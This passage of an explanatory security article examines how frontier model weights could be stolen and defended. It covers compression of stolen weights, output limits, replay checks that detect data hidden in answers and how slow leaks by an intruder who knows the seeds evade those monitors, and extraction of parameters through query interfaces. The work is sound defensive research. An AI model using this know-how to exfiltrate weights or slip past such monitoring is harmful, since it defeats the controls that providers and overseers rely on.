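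The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it lost 22 points, about half of its lead over guessing, and scored 8 points below the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B. Qwen2-1.5B compressed to 2.03 bits also beat it, by 7 points, with a file less than a third the size. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the new method was not meaningfully better than AQLM.

Qwen2-7B received only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, and more might have recovered much of the lost quality. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. A thief with enough hardware could retrain the model for longer, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

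MMLU also makes the small model look better than it is. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text. On a geometric average, Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. At 0.58 bits, the probability was more than 60% lower than the original's. For Qwen2-7B at 1.52 bits, it fell by about half.

The experiments did not test mathematical reasoning, programming or long agentic tasks, which are a large part of what customers pay frontier companies for. Both models date from 2024 and are hundreds of times smaller than K3.

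### The claim of 16-fold to 100-fold

The paper's abstract claims compression of 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure is slightly too high, because going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is 14-fold compression. Compressing 16-fold would require exactly one bit per parameter, which the MMLU tests did not include.

Hundredfold compression would mean 0.16 bits per weight. The smallest version tested on MMLU had 0.58 bits per weight, or 28-fold compression, and it lost 8 points. The paper also gives two different points at which the performance of a 70-million-parameter model starts to drop sharply, about 0.1 bits in the text and 0.5 to 0.6 in the graph's caption.

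The main evidence for extreme compression comes from Meta's Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues report that its weights could be compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, with very little error. They measured error as the average squared difference between the original and restored weights. They state that they did not run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, and they did not check whether the restored model could answer questions.

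Such a small error at 0.1 bits would be surprising. For independent numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, information theory gives the smallest possible average squared error at *R* bits per number:

smallest error = variance × 2^(−2*R*)

If the weights were independent and Gaussian, the smallest possible mean squared error after compression would be 0.4% of their variance at 4 bits per weight, 20% at 1.15 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights are not fully independent, and a compressor can exploit whatever structure they have, but restoring them almost perfectly from 0.1 bits each would take an extraordinary amount of structure.

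The way the paper measures error may explain this. It uses absolute error, not error relative to the size of the weights, and weights tend to be smaller in wider networks. If the typical weight were 0.01, replacing every weight with zero would give an average squared error of only 0.0001, but the model would be useless. The same effect could explain some of the paper's evidence that larger models are easier to compress.

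A thief would also gain less from compression than these ratios suggest, because they all start from 16 bits. An intruder on a server that runs a 4-bit model starts from a file a quarter the size of the 16-bit version. Going from 4.25 bits to 1.15 is 3.7-fold compression, and no one has shown that a model trained with 4-bit weights tolerates it as well as Qwen2-1.5B did.

For a trillion-parameter model, 144 GB is therefore the smallest size at which these experiments offer some evidence of a nearly intact model, and that evidence comes only from a knowledge test. A provider setting its level of protection should plan for a smaller size, since methods improve and a damaged copy may still be valuable. Brown and colleagues use 0.5 bits per parameter, or 62.5 GB per trillion parameters, to estimate how long a theft would take, but the 12.5 GB figure has no comparable support.

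The thief also has to compress the weights before sending them, which takes computing power on the provider's servers. The paper's risk model leaves out this computation, although the paper acknowledges that the provider might detect it.

### How much a parameter can store

Two studies have estimated how much information a parameter can hold by training models on material they could not guess. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies and found that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random strings and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. The first study measured retrievable facts and the second measured raw memorization, so their estimates need not agree. For a trillion parameters, the estimates imply capacities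 of 250 GB and 450 GB.

These capacities do limit compression when a model stores facts that nobody could guess or look up. If a trillion-parameter model held 2 trillion bits of such facts, no 144 GB file could preserve them all, because the file has only 1.15 trillion bits.

However, they don't set a minimum size for a useful stolen copy. A real model may store far less than its capacity, and much of what it stores is public. Retraining on public text can restore some of that, and this text never has to pass through the provider's network. A thief may also not care about many of the facts. MMLU mostly covers textbook material, so a compressed model could lose many obscure facts without scoring lower on it.

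The estimates don't guarantee that a model can shrink to 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter without damage. They measure how much a network can memorize, while a useful model also needs skills such as following an argument or writing a program. Even if a short encoding of a particular set of weights exists, there may be no practical way to find it.

### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. Weights that vary together are easier to compress, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a later model in the same series, on another 100 million tokens while penalizing such correlations. This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress. A stolen file of 144 GB would grow to at most 158 GB, which would barely hinder a thief.

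In 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed another idea, which relies on a slow theft having to move the file in fragments. Since different weights can produce the same answers, the provider can regularly change pairs of matrices in ways that cancel out. Fragments from different days then no longer fit together.

The researchers show that an intruder can largely undo these changes, and they conclude that the scheme is not enough by itself. In their tests, recovering a single layer took few resources, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights hindered reconstruction and lowered the MMLU score by 6%, but the researchers don't expect it to stop a sophisticated intruder.

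The paper describes a forensic watermark as the most promising of its defences. The watermark hides a 128-bit message in the weights that records when and where each copy was in use, so the owner can trace a leak. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the message was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

That test is mild compared with the theft the same paper describes, in which the thief compresses the weights to about one bit each and retrains them on a billion tokens. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and reading it requires access to the stolen weights, so an owner who can only send prompts to a suspected copy can't check for it.

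## Setting an output limit and judging what it buys

Even after heavy compression, the weights of a frontier model take up more than a hundred gigabytes, while a page-long answer takes up about three kilobytes. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this difference as a defence in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. If a provider limits the total amount of data that can leave its servers, customers still get their answers, but even an intruder who controls every server would need a long time to get the weights out.

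An output limit is easier to enforce than most security measures because the provider only has to count the bytes on a few cables, rather than find the flaws in a huge amount of software. Greenblatt suggests a building with a single entrance for people, power and data. Splitters on the outgoing optical fibres would feed several separate counters, some made from unusual hardware in case the standard kind contains a back door. The outgoing cables would also be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, so some protection would remain even if every counter failed.

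The weights would be kept in an inner data centre. An outer one would pass customers' prompts in and send the answers back out. The inner data centre would compress each answer using a weak model, and the outer one would restore the text with a copy of that model. The output limit has to apply between the two, because customers receive the text at full size. The outer data centre has no strict limit, so the weak model should be one whose theft the provider could tolerate. Keeping reasoning traces and rejected drafts inside could reduce the output further. The provider's own researchers, who may use the model heavily, could work on computers next to the inner data centre, behind a separate limit.

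Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that such a limit could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical attacks, such as carrying out a storage device. Greenblatt gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence, though without strong guarantees. These are the personal guesses of someone who is not a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject, and did not have the companies' traffic data.

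### Lifetime output and the size of the file

The optimistic case depends on how much text a model generates before its successor replaces it. If all that text takes up less space than the model's weights, an intruder cannot use it to smuggle out the entire weight file.

Greenblatt expected the two to be roughly similar in size, because a company that runs a model on vastly more tokens than it used for training would probably have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt thought a company's best model would process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for spending a training budget, gives a model one parameter for every 20 training tokens. A trillion-parameter model would then train on 20 trillion tokens. If it processed another 20 trillion for customers, and a tenth of those were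 output, it would write two tokens per parameter over its lifetime, or 200 if it processed a hundred times as many.

Greenblatt also made a rough estimate for GPT-6, then hypothetical, assuming 100 TB of compressed weights and enough output to write a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weight file.

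The amount of text now looks realistic. If output made up a tenth of the tokens that Google's APIs processed in October 2026, those APIs would produce 800 trillion output tokens in about six months, although many models share that traffic. The other two assumptions look too favourable. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest models of late 2026 probably take up 0.5 to 5 TB. The best lossless compression of chatbot answers described above takes 1.37 bits per token, which would reduce the text to 137 TB, 27 times the size of a 5 TB file. In an experiment for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger trained small models to predict the answers of larger ones and got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures.

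In a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because companies, particularly OpenAI, had moved towards smaller models. Greenblatt added that this change mattered less than it seemed because these models write many reasoning tokens that customers don't usually receive. Some models, such as Kimi K3, have since become very large again, but traffic has also grown.

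A limit can therefore slow the theft of a popular model but not prevent it. Greenblatt's original argument still holds for a model that a company keeps for its own research, if little of its output leaves the building.

### The time budget

How slow the theft becomes is a matter of division:

days needed = compressed size of the weights / data per day that an intruder could use

Suppose a trillion-parameter model's weights take up 1 TB, at 8 bits per parameter, and the provider sends out 1 TB of text a day. If the output limit is also 1 TB a day, an intruder who can use all of it needs one day to steal the weights. If the provider compresses its text tenfold and lowers the limit to 100 GB a day, the theft takes ten days. Both times would be shorter if the weights took up less space. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

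| Bits per parameter | Weight file | Limit of 1 TB a day | Limit of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days |
| 0.5 | 62.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |

A thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter would cancel almost all the benefit of compressing the text, though nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. Compressing the text also helps only if the provider lowers the output limit to match.

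An intruder probably couldn't use all the outgoing data. Greenblatt argues that a large amount of fake traffic would be hard to keep up for long, and that real customers would notice if their answers became strange. If the intruder could use only a tenth of the traffic, all the times in the table would be ten times as long. Greenblatt gives no figure for this share, so a cautious provider should plan as if the intruder could use all the traffic.

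An intruder who receives the data through ordinary accounts may also have to pay for it. One commenter in an online discussion estimated that extracting a 1 TB model would take 57 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million, at $25 per million tokens. The estimate assumes the maximum of about 17.6 bits per token, but the commenter confused bytes with bits. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the theft would take about 455 billion tokens and cost about $11 million. A 144 GB file would cost $1.6 million. These are minimum costs, because text that has to look ordinary carries far less data per token.

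### Rerunning answers to look for hidden data

An output limit counts every outgoing byte as a possible piece of the weights. The same limit protects the weights much better if the provider can show that nearly all of those bytes are genuine answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking this by rerunning some of the queries.

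A computer derives its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the provider records the seed for each answer, it can rerun the prompt with that seed on a trusted copy of the model and should get the same tokens, apart from a few that differ because of the small rounding differences that also complicate text compression. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed on four open models when there was no attack. Hiding data in an answer means changing what the model would have written, so an attacker can hide very little if nearly every token has to match.

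Rinberg and colleagues describe a system in which a server outside the intruder's control logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample, and security staff investigate large discrepancies. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing one, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would offer stronger guarantees, but for models the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

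The researchers calculated an upper limit on how much any intruder could send without failing the check, rather than testing one particular attack. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, that limit was below 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. At $25 per million tokens, the minimum cost of the theft would rise from $11 million to about $2.3 billion. If the weights were only 144 GB, the theft would take about 29 days.

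The gains from replay checking and text compression don't multiply, because replay checking limits how much hidden data each token can carry, and compressing the text doesn't reduce the number of tokens. In the example, compression alone leaves the intruder 100 GB a day, while replay checking leaves 5 GB with or without compression. The provider would still want the lower limit in case the check fails.

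The bound holds only if the verification server and the log are trustworthy, the intruder can't predict which answers the provider will check, and there is no side channel, such as signals in the timing of messages. The researchers tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the figure could differ for a frontier model with trillions. The paper also reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, 1% would mean about seven false alarms on a 500-word page, and 0.01% would mean one every 15 pages.

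### Very slow leaks

A patient intruder might change so little that no single answer looks suspicious. The October 2026 follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore combines evidence from many answers. Its monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer it checks, multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that the monitor counts as suspicious, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens on harmless traffic. The monitor sets λ, which works like the size of a bet, using earlier answers.

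Suppose *q* is 0.2 and λ stays at 2. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 2.6, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. On harmless traffic the average factor is at most 1, so the score seldom grows large. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. In this example, that would take six suspicious answers in a row. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of a suspicious mismatch. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the prompts and servers stay similar to those the researchers used to estimate *q*.

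The team simulated leaks from four models, with 1,000 runs of 250 answers for each setting. When the intruder didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught every leak, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Leaks were much harder to catch when the intruder knew the seeds. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor then caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token but only 6% of those at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose bound was 0.5%, it caught none, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token.

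At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 1 TB file would take about 260 trillion tokens, or more than 500 days of traffic for a provider that sends out 1 TB a day at two bytes per token. A 144 GB file would take about 76 days. Over such a period, a provider would check far more than 250 answers and might later catch some of these leaks, but the experiments don't show how many. The results also give providers a strong reason to keep the seeds secret.

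The follow-up also tested the 2025 alarm rule, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous ones but doesn't specify how to combine them over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had it raise the alarm at the first dangerous token, it missed every leak by an intruder without the seeds and raised false alarms in almost all of the harmless runs. A provider therefore can't expect a 200-fold slowdown from the 2025 rule with those settings. The results don't disprove the mathematical bound, because a different threshold or a response to suspicious tokens could give different results.

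Slow leaks are a bigger danger for small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 13 pages of text.

### Who limits output

Anthropic introduced output limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. The company's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that thieves would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after a serious break-in. The announcement doesn't give the size of the limit, and its wording suggests the company had not yet reached that goal.

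The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the limits as more experimental than the other main measures, many of which follow established practice. The limits have already had a side benefit, because the company had to find out where data was leaving its systems before it could restrict the flow. Anthropic also sees them as preparation for possibly having to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The ASL-3 measures are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

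An output limit also needs other controls, since a thief with an easier way to take the weights wouldn't extract them through the model's answers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists technical blocks that keep the weights from reaching cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even if the person has valid credentials.

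The company's next risk report still listed the output limits among ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have a known weakness. The company still didn't claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods, and said that no frontier developer could. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it makes other ways of copying its models harder.

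*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most detailed public guidance. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels in RAND's report on protecting weights. Security at this level should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, which the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed doesn't mean they endorse everything in the draft.

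The draft requires a hardware limit on the data that leaves each "weight enclave", the isolated group of systems with direct access to the weights. The limit has to work even if nobody notices a theft. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. A company that needs to move more data than the limit allows has to carry it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing reasoning tokens from answers and doing data-heavy work inside the enclave.

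This standard can't simply be applied to a public query interface, because it prohibits all connections between the protected network and the outside world. It is meant mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, where much of the value no longer comes from selling answers. According to the standard, an output limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and other controls are required where they aren't. A popular model whose lifetime output is many times the size of its weight file fails that condition.

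### Traffic peaks

A limit set for average traffic would cut customers off in busy hours, while one set for peak traffic leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. If peak traffic is three times the average, a limit at the peak lets an intruder send up to three times the average daily traffic, so the theft takes a third as long as it would with a limit at the average.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured such bursts in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They were studying a related limit on traffic between machines inside a data centre, intended to let outsiders verify that a company was running models and not training them. On a four-chip cluster, text requests stayed far below a limit of 1 MB per second, while image requests arriving at the same rate produced peaks of about 700 KB per second. Video requests had longer quiet periods between bursts because each clip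 took so long to compute. A limit of 1 MB per second allows 86 GB a day, and an intruder could use all of it if the provider enforced only the rate.

The provider can respond by limiting total output as well as the rate. A daily allowance can permit short bursts without permitting maximum traffic around the clock. Greenblatt describes counters for the total data sent for this purpose, and Thiergart and colleagues also recommend tracking bandwidth use. The provider can give images and video a separate allowance so that they don't inflate the one for text.

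If demand rises unexpectedly and the daily allowance runs out, the provider has to turn customers away or raise the limit. An intruder could exploit a limit that staff routinely raise under commercial pressure, so the provider needs to decide in advance who may change it and on what evidence.

### Several data centres and many sessions

Large providers keep copies of the same weights in many places. Suppose ten data centres each have an output limit of 100 GB a day. An intruder in one of them needs ten days to send out a 1 TB file, but an intruder in all ten can send a different tenth from each and finish in one day. The time budget should therefore use the combined limit of all the sites that one attack could plausibly reach. An attack that compromises one site may well compromise others with the same software and administrators.

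The problem also exists within a single data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that chips running DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, each produce up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate and two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips would send out 1.4 MB per second, or about 124 GB a day. An intruder who could use all of that output could send out a 144 GB file in 28 hours. This would barely change the company's total traffic, so each group of servers needs its own limit.

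A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* raised a similar objection about customers' sessions. If each session leaked only 128 bytes, 10 million sessions a month would take about 500 months to leak a model of 0.64 TB, but a billion sessions a month would take only five. Greenblatt replied that the post already counts the total output of all sessions. Spreading the theft over more sessions therefore doesn't help an intruder get past a limit on the total. The objection does show that the provider must adjust the limit as its number of customers changes, since a hundred times as many customers would require a hundred times the allowance.

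Another commenter pointed out that employees may download large amounts of output or server logs for analysis. Greenblatt agreed that this could be a large part of the traffic, and suggested moving such work to computers beside the protected data centre. The provider would then have to protect those computers too, but it can limit how many chips they have, which limits how useful stolen weights would be there.

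### Theft before anyone responds

Detection can stop a theft only if someone can act on it in time. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server, and the theft could be over before the security team reads the first alert. A replay check that runs hours later would detect the theft too late to prevent it.

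A hardware limit doesn't have this weakness, because it slows the intruder down from the first second and doesn't wait for an alarm. The two measures work best together, with the limit providing time and the replay check making it likely that somebody uses that time. The provider can set the limit by working backwards from its own response time:

usable data per day < compressed size of the weights / days needed to detect and stop a theft

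A breach may take much longer to detect than to contain. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't reach the weights, and a limit on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped them from using the model. But if a weight theft went unnoticed for as long, the provider would have to keep usable outgoing data below about 10 GB a day to protect a 144 GB file. In the earlier example, a limit of 100 GB a day would be far too high, while the 5 GB that remain with replay checking would be low enough.

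The slowest thefts may take so long that the model is out of date by the time they finish. Rinberg and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, because weights that take months or years to steal may no longer be worth much. This reasoning holds for a company worried about competitors, but it is less reassuring if the concern is misuse, since a model that could help with a dangerous task a year ago can still help with it today.

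### What a limit leaves open

Greenblatt lists among the remaining concerns that an intruder who can't take the weights could still run the model on the provider's servers, without monitoring or safeguards. This is probably much less harmful than losing the weights, because the access ends when the provider discovers the break-in.

Research methods also need separate protection. RAND points out that algorithmic insights, the ideas that let a company train better models with the same computing power, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and a competitor could use them to train its own model without stealing any weights.

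The main gap is that a paying customer can still train a model on the answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists a volume of roughly 10,000 transcripts or more among Anthropic's criteria for a successful distillation attack. Even at 20,000 tokens per transcript, 10,000 transcripts would come to about 800 MB of plain text, less than 1% of what a 100 GB daily limit allows. A lower limit would cut off ordinary customers long before it stopped this one, and a replay check wouldn't catch this customer either, because every answer in the collection would be genuine.

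## Checking whether answers reveal exact parameters

A customer with a large collection of genuine answers from a model can train a copy on them or use them as measurements to calculate the original's parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 proof by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that, for one kind of neural network, the outputs determine the architecture and all the weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the neurons. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs, but a customer gets only a limited number of rounded answers, so the practical question is how much of the model those answers determine.

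### Small models

The simplest models need only school algebra. Suppose a bank's model estimates from income and debt whether an applicant will repay a loan. If it uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, its probability *p* satisfies

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt + *b*

Each answer gives one equation with three unknowns, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, so three different applicants are normally enough to work them out.

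Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted on commercial services. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model for handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries to copy one trained on census data. With a different method, they copied two decision trees on another service, BigML, in 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The copies matched the originals, which the researchers had trained in their own accounts, on every input the researchers tested. The services returned probabilities to many decimal places, which made copying much easier. When the researchers used only the predicted category, some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

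Neural networks are harder because a single linear formula doesn't describe them. Most of the research concerns networks that use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2*x* − 6) outputs zero until *x* reaches 3, and then its output rises by 2 for every unit of *x*. Anyone who sees the graph can work out the 2 and the 6 from the slope and the position of the kink. A network with many neurons has many kinks, and each one carries information about the neuron that causes it.

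Jagielski and colleagues used these kinks to recover networks with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between the input and the output). The networks had 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, and recovering them took 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. The copy of the largest network classified only 2 of 10,000 test images differently from the original. When they also trained the copy to correct its remaining errors, they could copy a network with 400,000 parameters at 99.3% agreement.

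A copied model can agree with the original on test images and still have large errors in individual weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) reports that, for a network of 100,480 parameters, the earlier method's largest error in any weight was about 0.29. The paper's new method reduced this to about a billionth, using two and a half times as many queries. It also worked on networks with two or three hidden layers, which it recovered one layer at a time, starting from the input.

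To reach that precision, the attacker had to know the network's architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and see the complete output in 64-bit precision. The researchers also had to try every combination of signs in a layer, because the kinks determine each neuron's incoming weights only up to a shared plus or minus. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations, far too many to try.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved the sign problem for an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters. They found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already had the weights apart from their signs, so it did not extract the complete network. The existing method for obtaining these unsigned values failed in practice beyond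 the third layer.

*Navigating the Deep* also presents the first complete extraction whose computing time doesn't grow exponentially with network size. It recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight neurons. The layer sizes imply about 7,000 parameters for one network and 25,000 for another. The copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of possible inputs.

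Keeping the architecture secret does little to protect networks of this kind. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the number of layers and their sizes along with the weights. On two networks from the 2020 paper, one version of their method needed no more queries than the attack that was given the architecture from the start.

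| Source | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | 150,000 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 |
| Shen and colleagues, architecture unknown | 2 | 55,050 | 8.4 million |

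All of these experiments used numerical outputs. An interface that returns only a category reveals much less, at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits per answer if there are ten categories. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, tried to extract networks from such answers, but several steps of their experiments still relied on inside information, including some of the true weights. Even with this help, their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Copies of two very small networks agreed on 98.9% to 99.9% of inputs, but the paper warns that even this doesn't show that the parameters have been recovered.

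Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks are practically impossible to extract because they behave unusually on only a tiny fraction of inputs. For images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, extracting a network about 30 neurons wide can take on the order of 256^10 queries, a 25-digit number. No method can therefore guarantee a perfect copy of every network, but a provider can't rely on this for protection, because the proof covers only specially constructed networks.

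### Five obstacles in language models

In their 2024 paper on production language models, Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why the earlier methods don't work there.

The methods for small networks change an input number by a tiny amount and measure the effect. Language models take tokens as input, and there are no intermediate values between tokens such as "cat" and "dog", so a text query can't make such a small change.

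Language models also mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their graphs have no kinks. They contain components that the methods can't handle, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Size is another obstacle. Meta's LLaMA 7B, a small language model by current standards, has nearly 70,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and a trillion-parameter model has ten million times as many.

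Finally, the interfaces return numbers of limited precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), a paper on stealing weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, still gives this as a reason why extraction through queries wouldn't work on the image models it targeted. Those models calculate with 16-bit numbers, and the query methods typically need 64 bits.

Two papers from August 2026 have partly overcome the problem of smooth functions. Both deal with feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a language model's parameters and alternate with the attention components. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) studies blocks from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When the blocks calculated in high precision, reconstructions of six Qwen blocks typically had errors below 0.001%. With the lower precision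 that models use in practice, the typical error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no reconstruction matched every stored weight.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used 8,193 queries to recover part of the weights of blocks in small image models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the directions of the recovered weights averaged 0.92 for one smooth function and 0.94 for another. When they put a reconstructed block into the original model, more than 92% of its classifications stayed the same. At first, rounding the outputs or adding noise substantially reduced recovery, but the score returned to about 0.91 once they adapted their measurements.

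The number of queries this method needs grows with the square of the block's input width. The 8,193 queries were for a width of 64, and a width of 4,096 would take about 34 million for a single set of measurements. Both papers also assume that the attacker can feed numbers directly into a block and read its output. An ordinary customer sends text to the whole model and sees only the final result. Shi and Fu write that deriving a block's responses from that result "remains unsolved". Hasan and Vassilev point out that the assumption is more realistic for a service that runs part of a model on the customer's device or lets customers call parts of it separately.

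### Why the scores reveal the width

Carlini and colleagues avoided the obstacles by starting with the model's final layer instead of its first. The final layer is a single matrix with no activation function, smooth or kinked, and its output is close to what some interfaces return.

A toy model with one internal value and a vocabulary of three tokens illustrates the principle. Its final layer has three weights, 2, 1 and −1, and each token's score is its weight times the internal value.

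| Internal value | Score of "cat" | Score of "dog" | Score of "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

Three independent scores could form any point in three-dimensional space. Here, every row is a multiple of the first, so all the points lie on one line. Someone who sees only the scores can tell that they come from a single internal value. With two internal values, the points would normally fill a plane, and with three, the whole space.

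A real model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each prompt then gives a list of 100,000 scores, but all the lists lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. Once someone has 4,096 sufficiently different lists, every further list is a combination of those. In matrix notation,

**Q** = **W** · **H**

where the columns of **Q** are the lists of scores, **W** is the final layer, and the columns of **H** are the internal states. The rank of **Q**, which is the number of columns that aren't combinations of others, can't exceed the width. With enough varied prompts, it normally equals the width.

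Most interfaces that return scores return log-probabilities, not logits, but the pattern is still there. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the probabilities have the same low-dimensional structure. In the toy model, softmax may shift all three scores in a row by the same amount. Subtracting each row's average removes this shift, and the rows are still multiples of one another.

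Because of rounding, no real list is an exact combination of others, so researchers measure how much each additional dimension contributes and look for a sudden drop. On the open models LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, the drop came at the true widths of 4,096 and 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with a width of 768, it came at 757. Carlini and colleagues found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, which explains the lower figure.

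The lists of scores also determine the final layer, up to an unknown transformation. If the toy model's weights were doubled to 4, 2 and −2 and its internal values were halved, the scores would stay the same. For a model of width *h*, the unknown transformation is an *h* × *h* matrix **G**. An outsider can find **W** · **G** but not **W**, because a model with final layer **W** · **G** and internal states that compensate for **G** would return the same scores.

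### Final layers for $4 and $12

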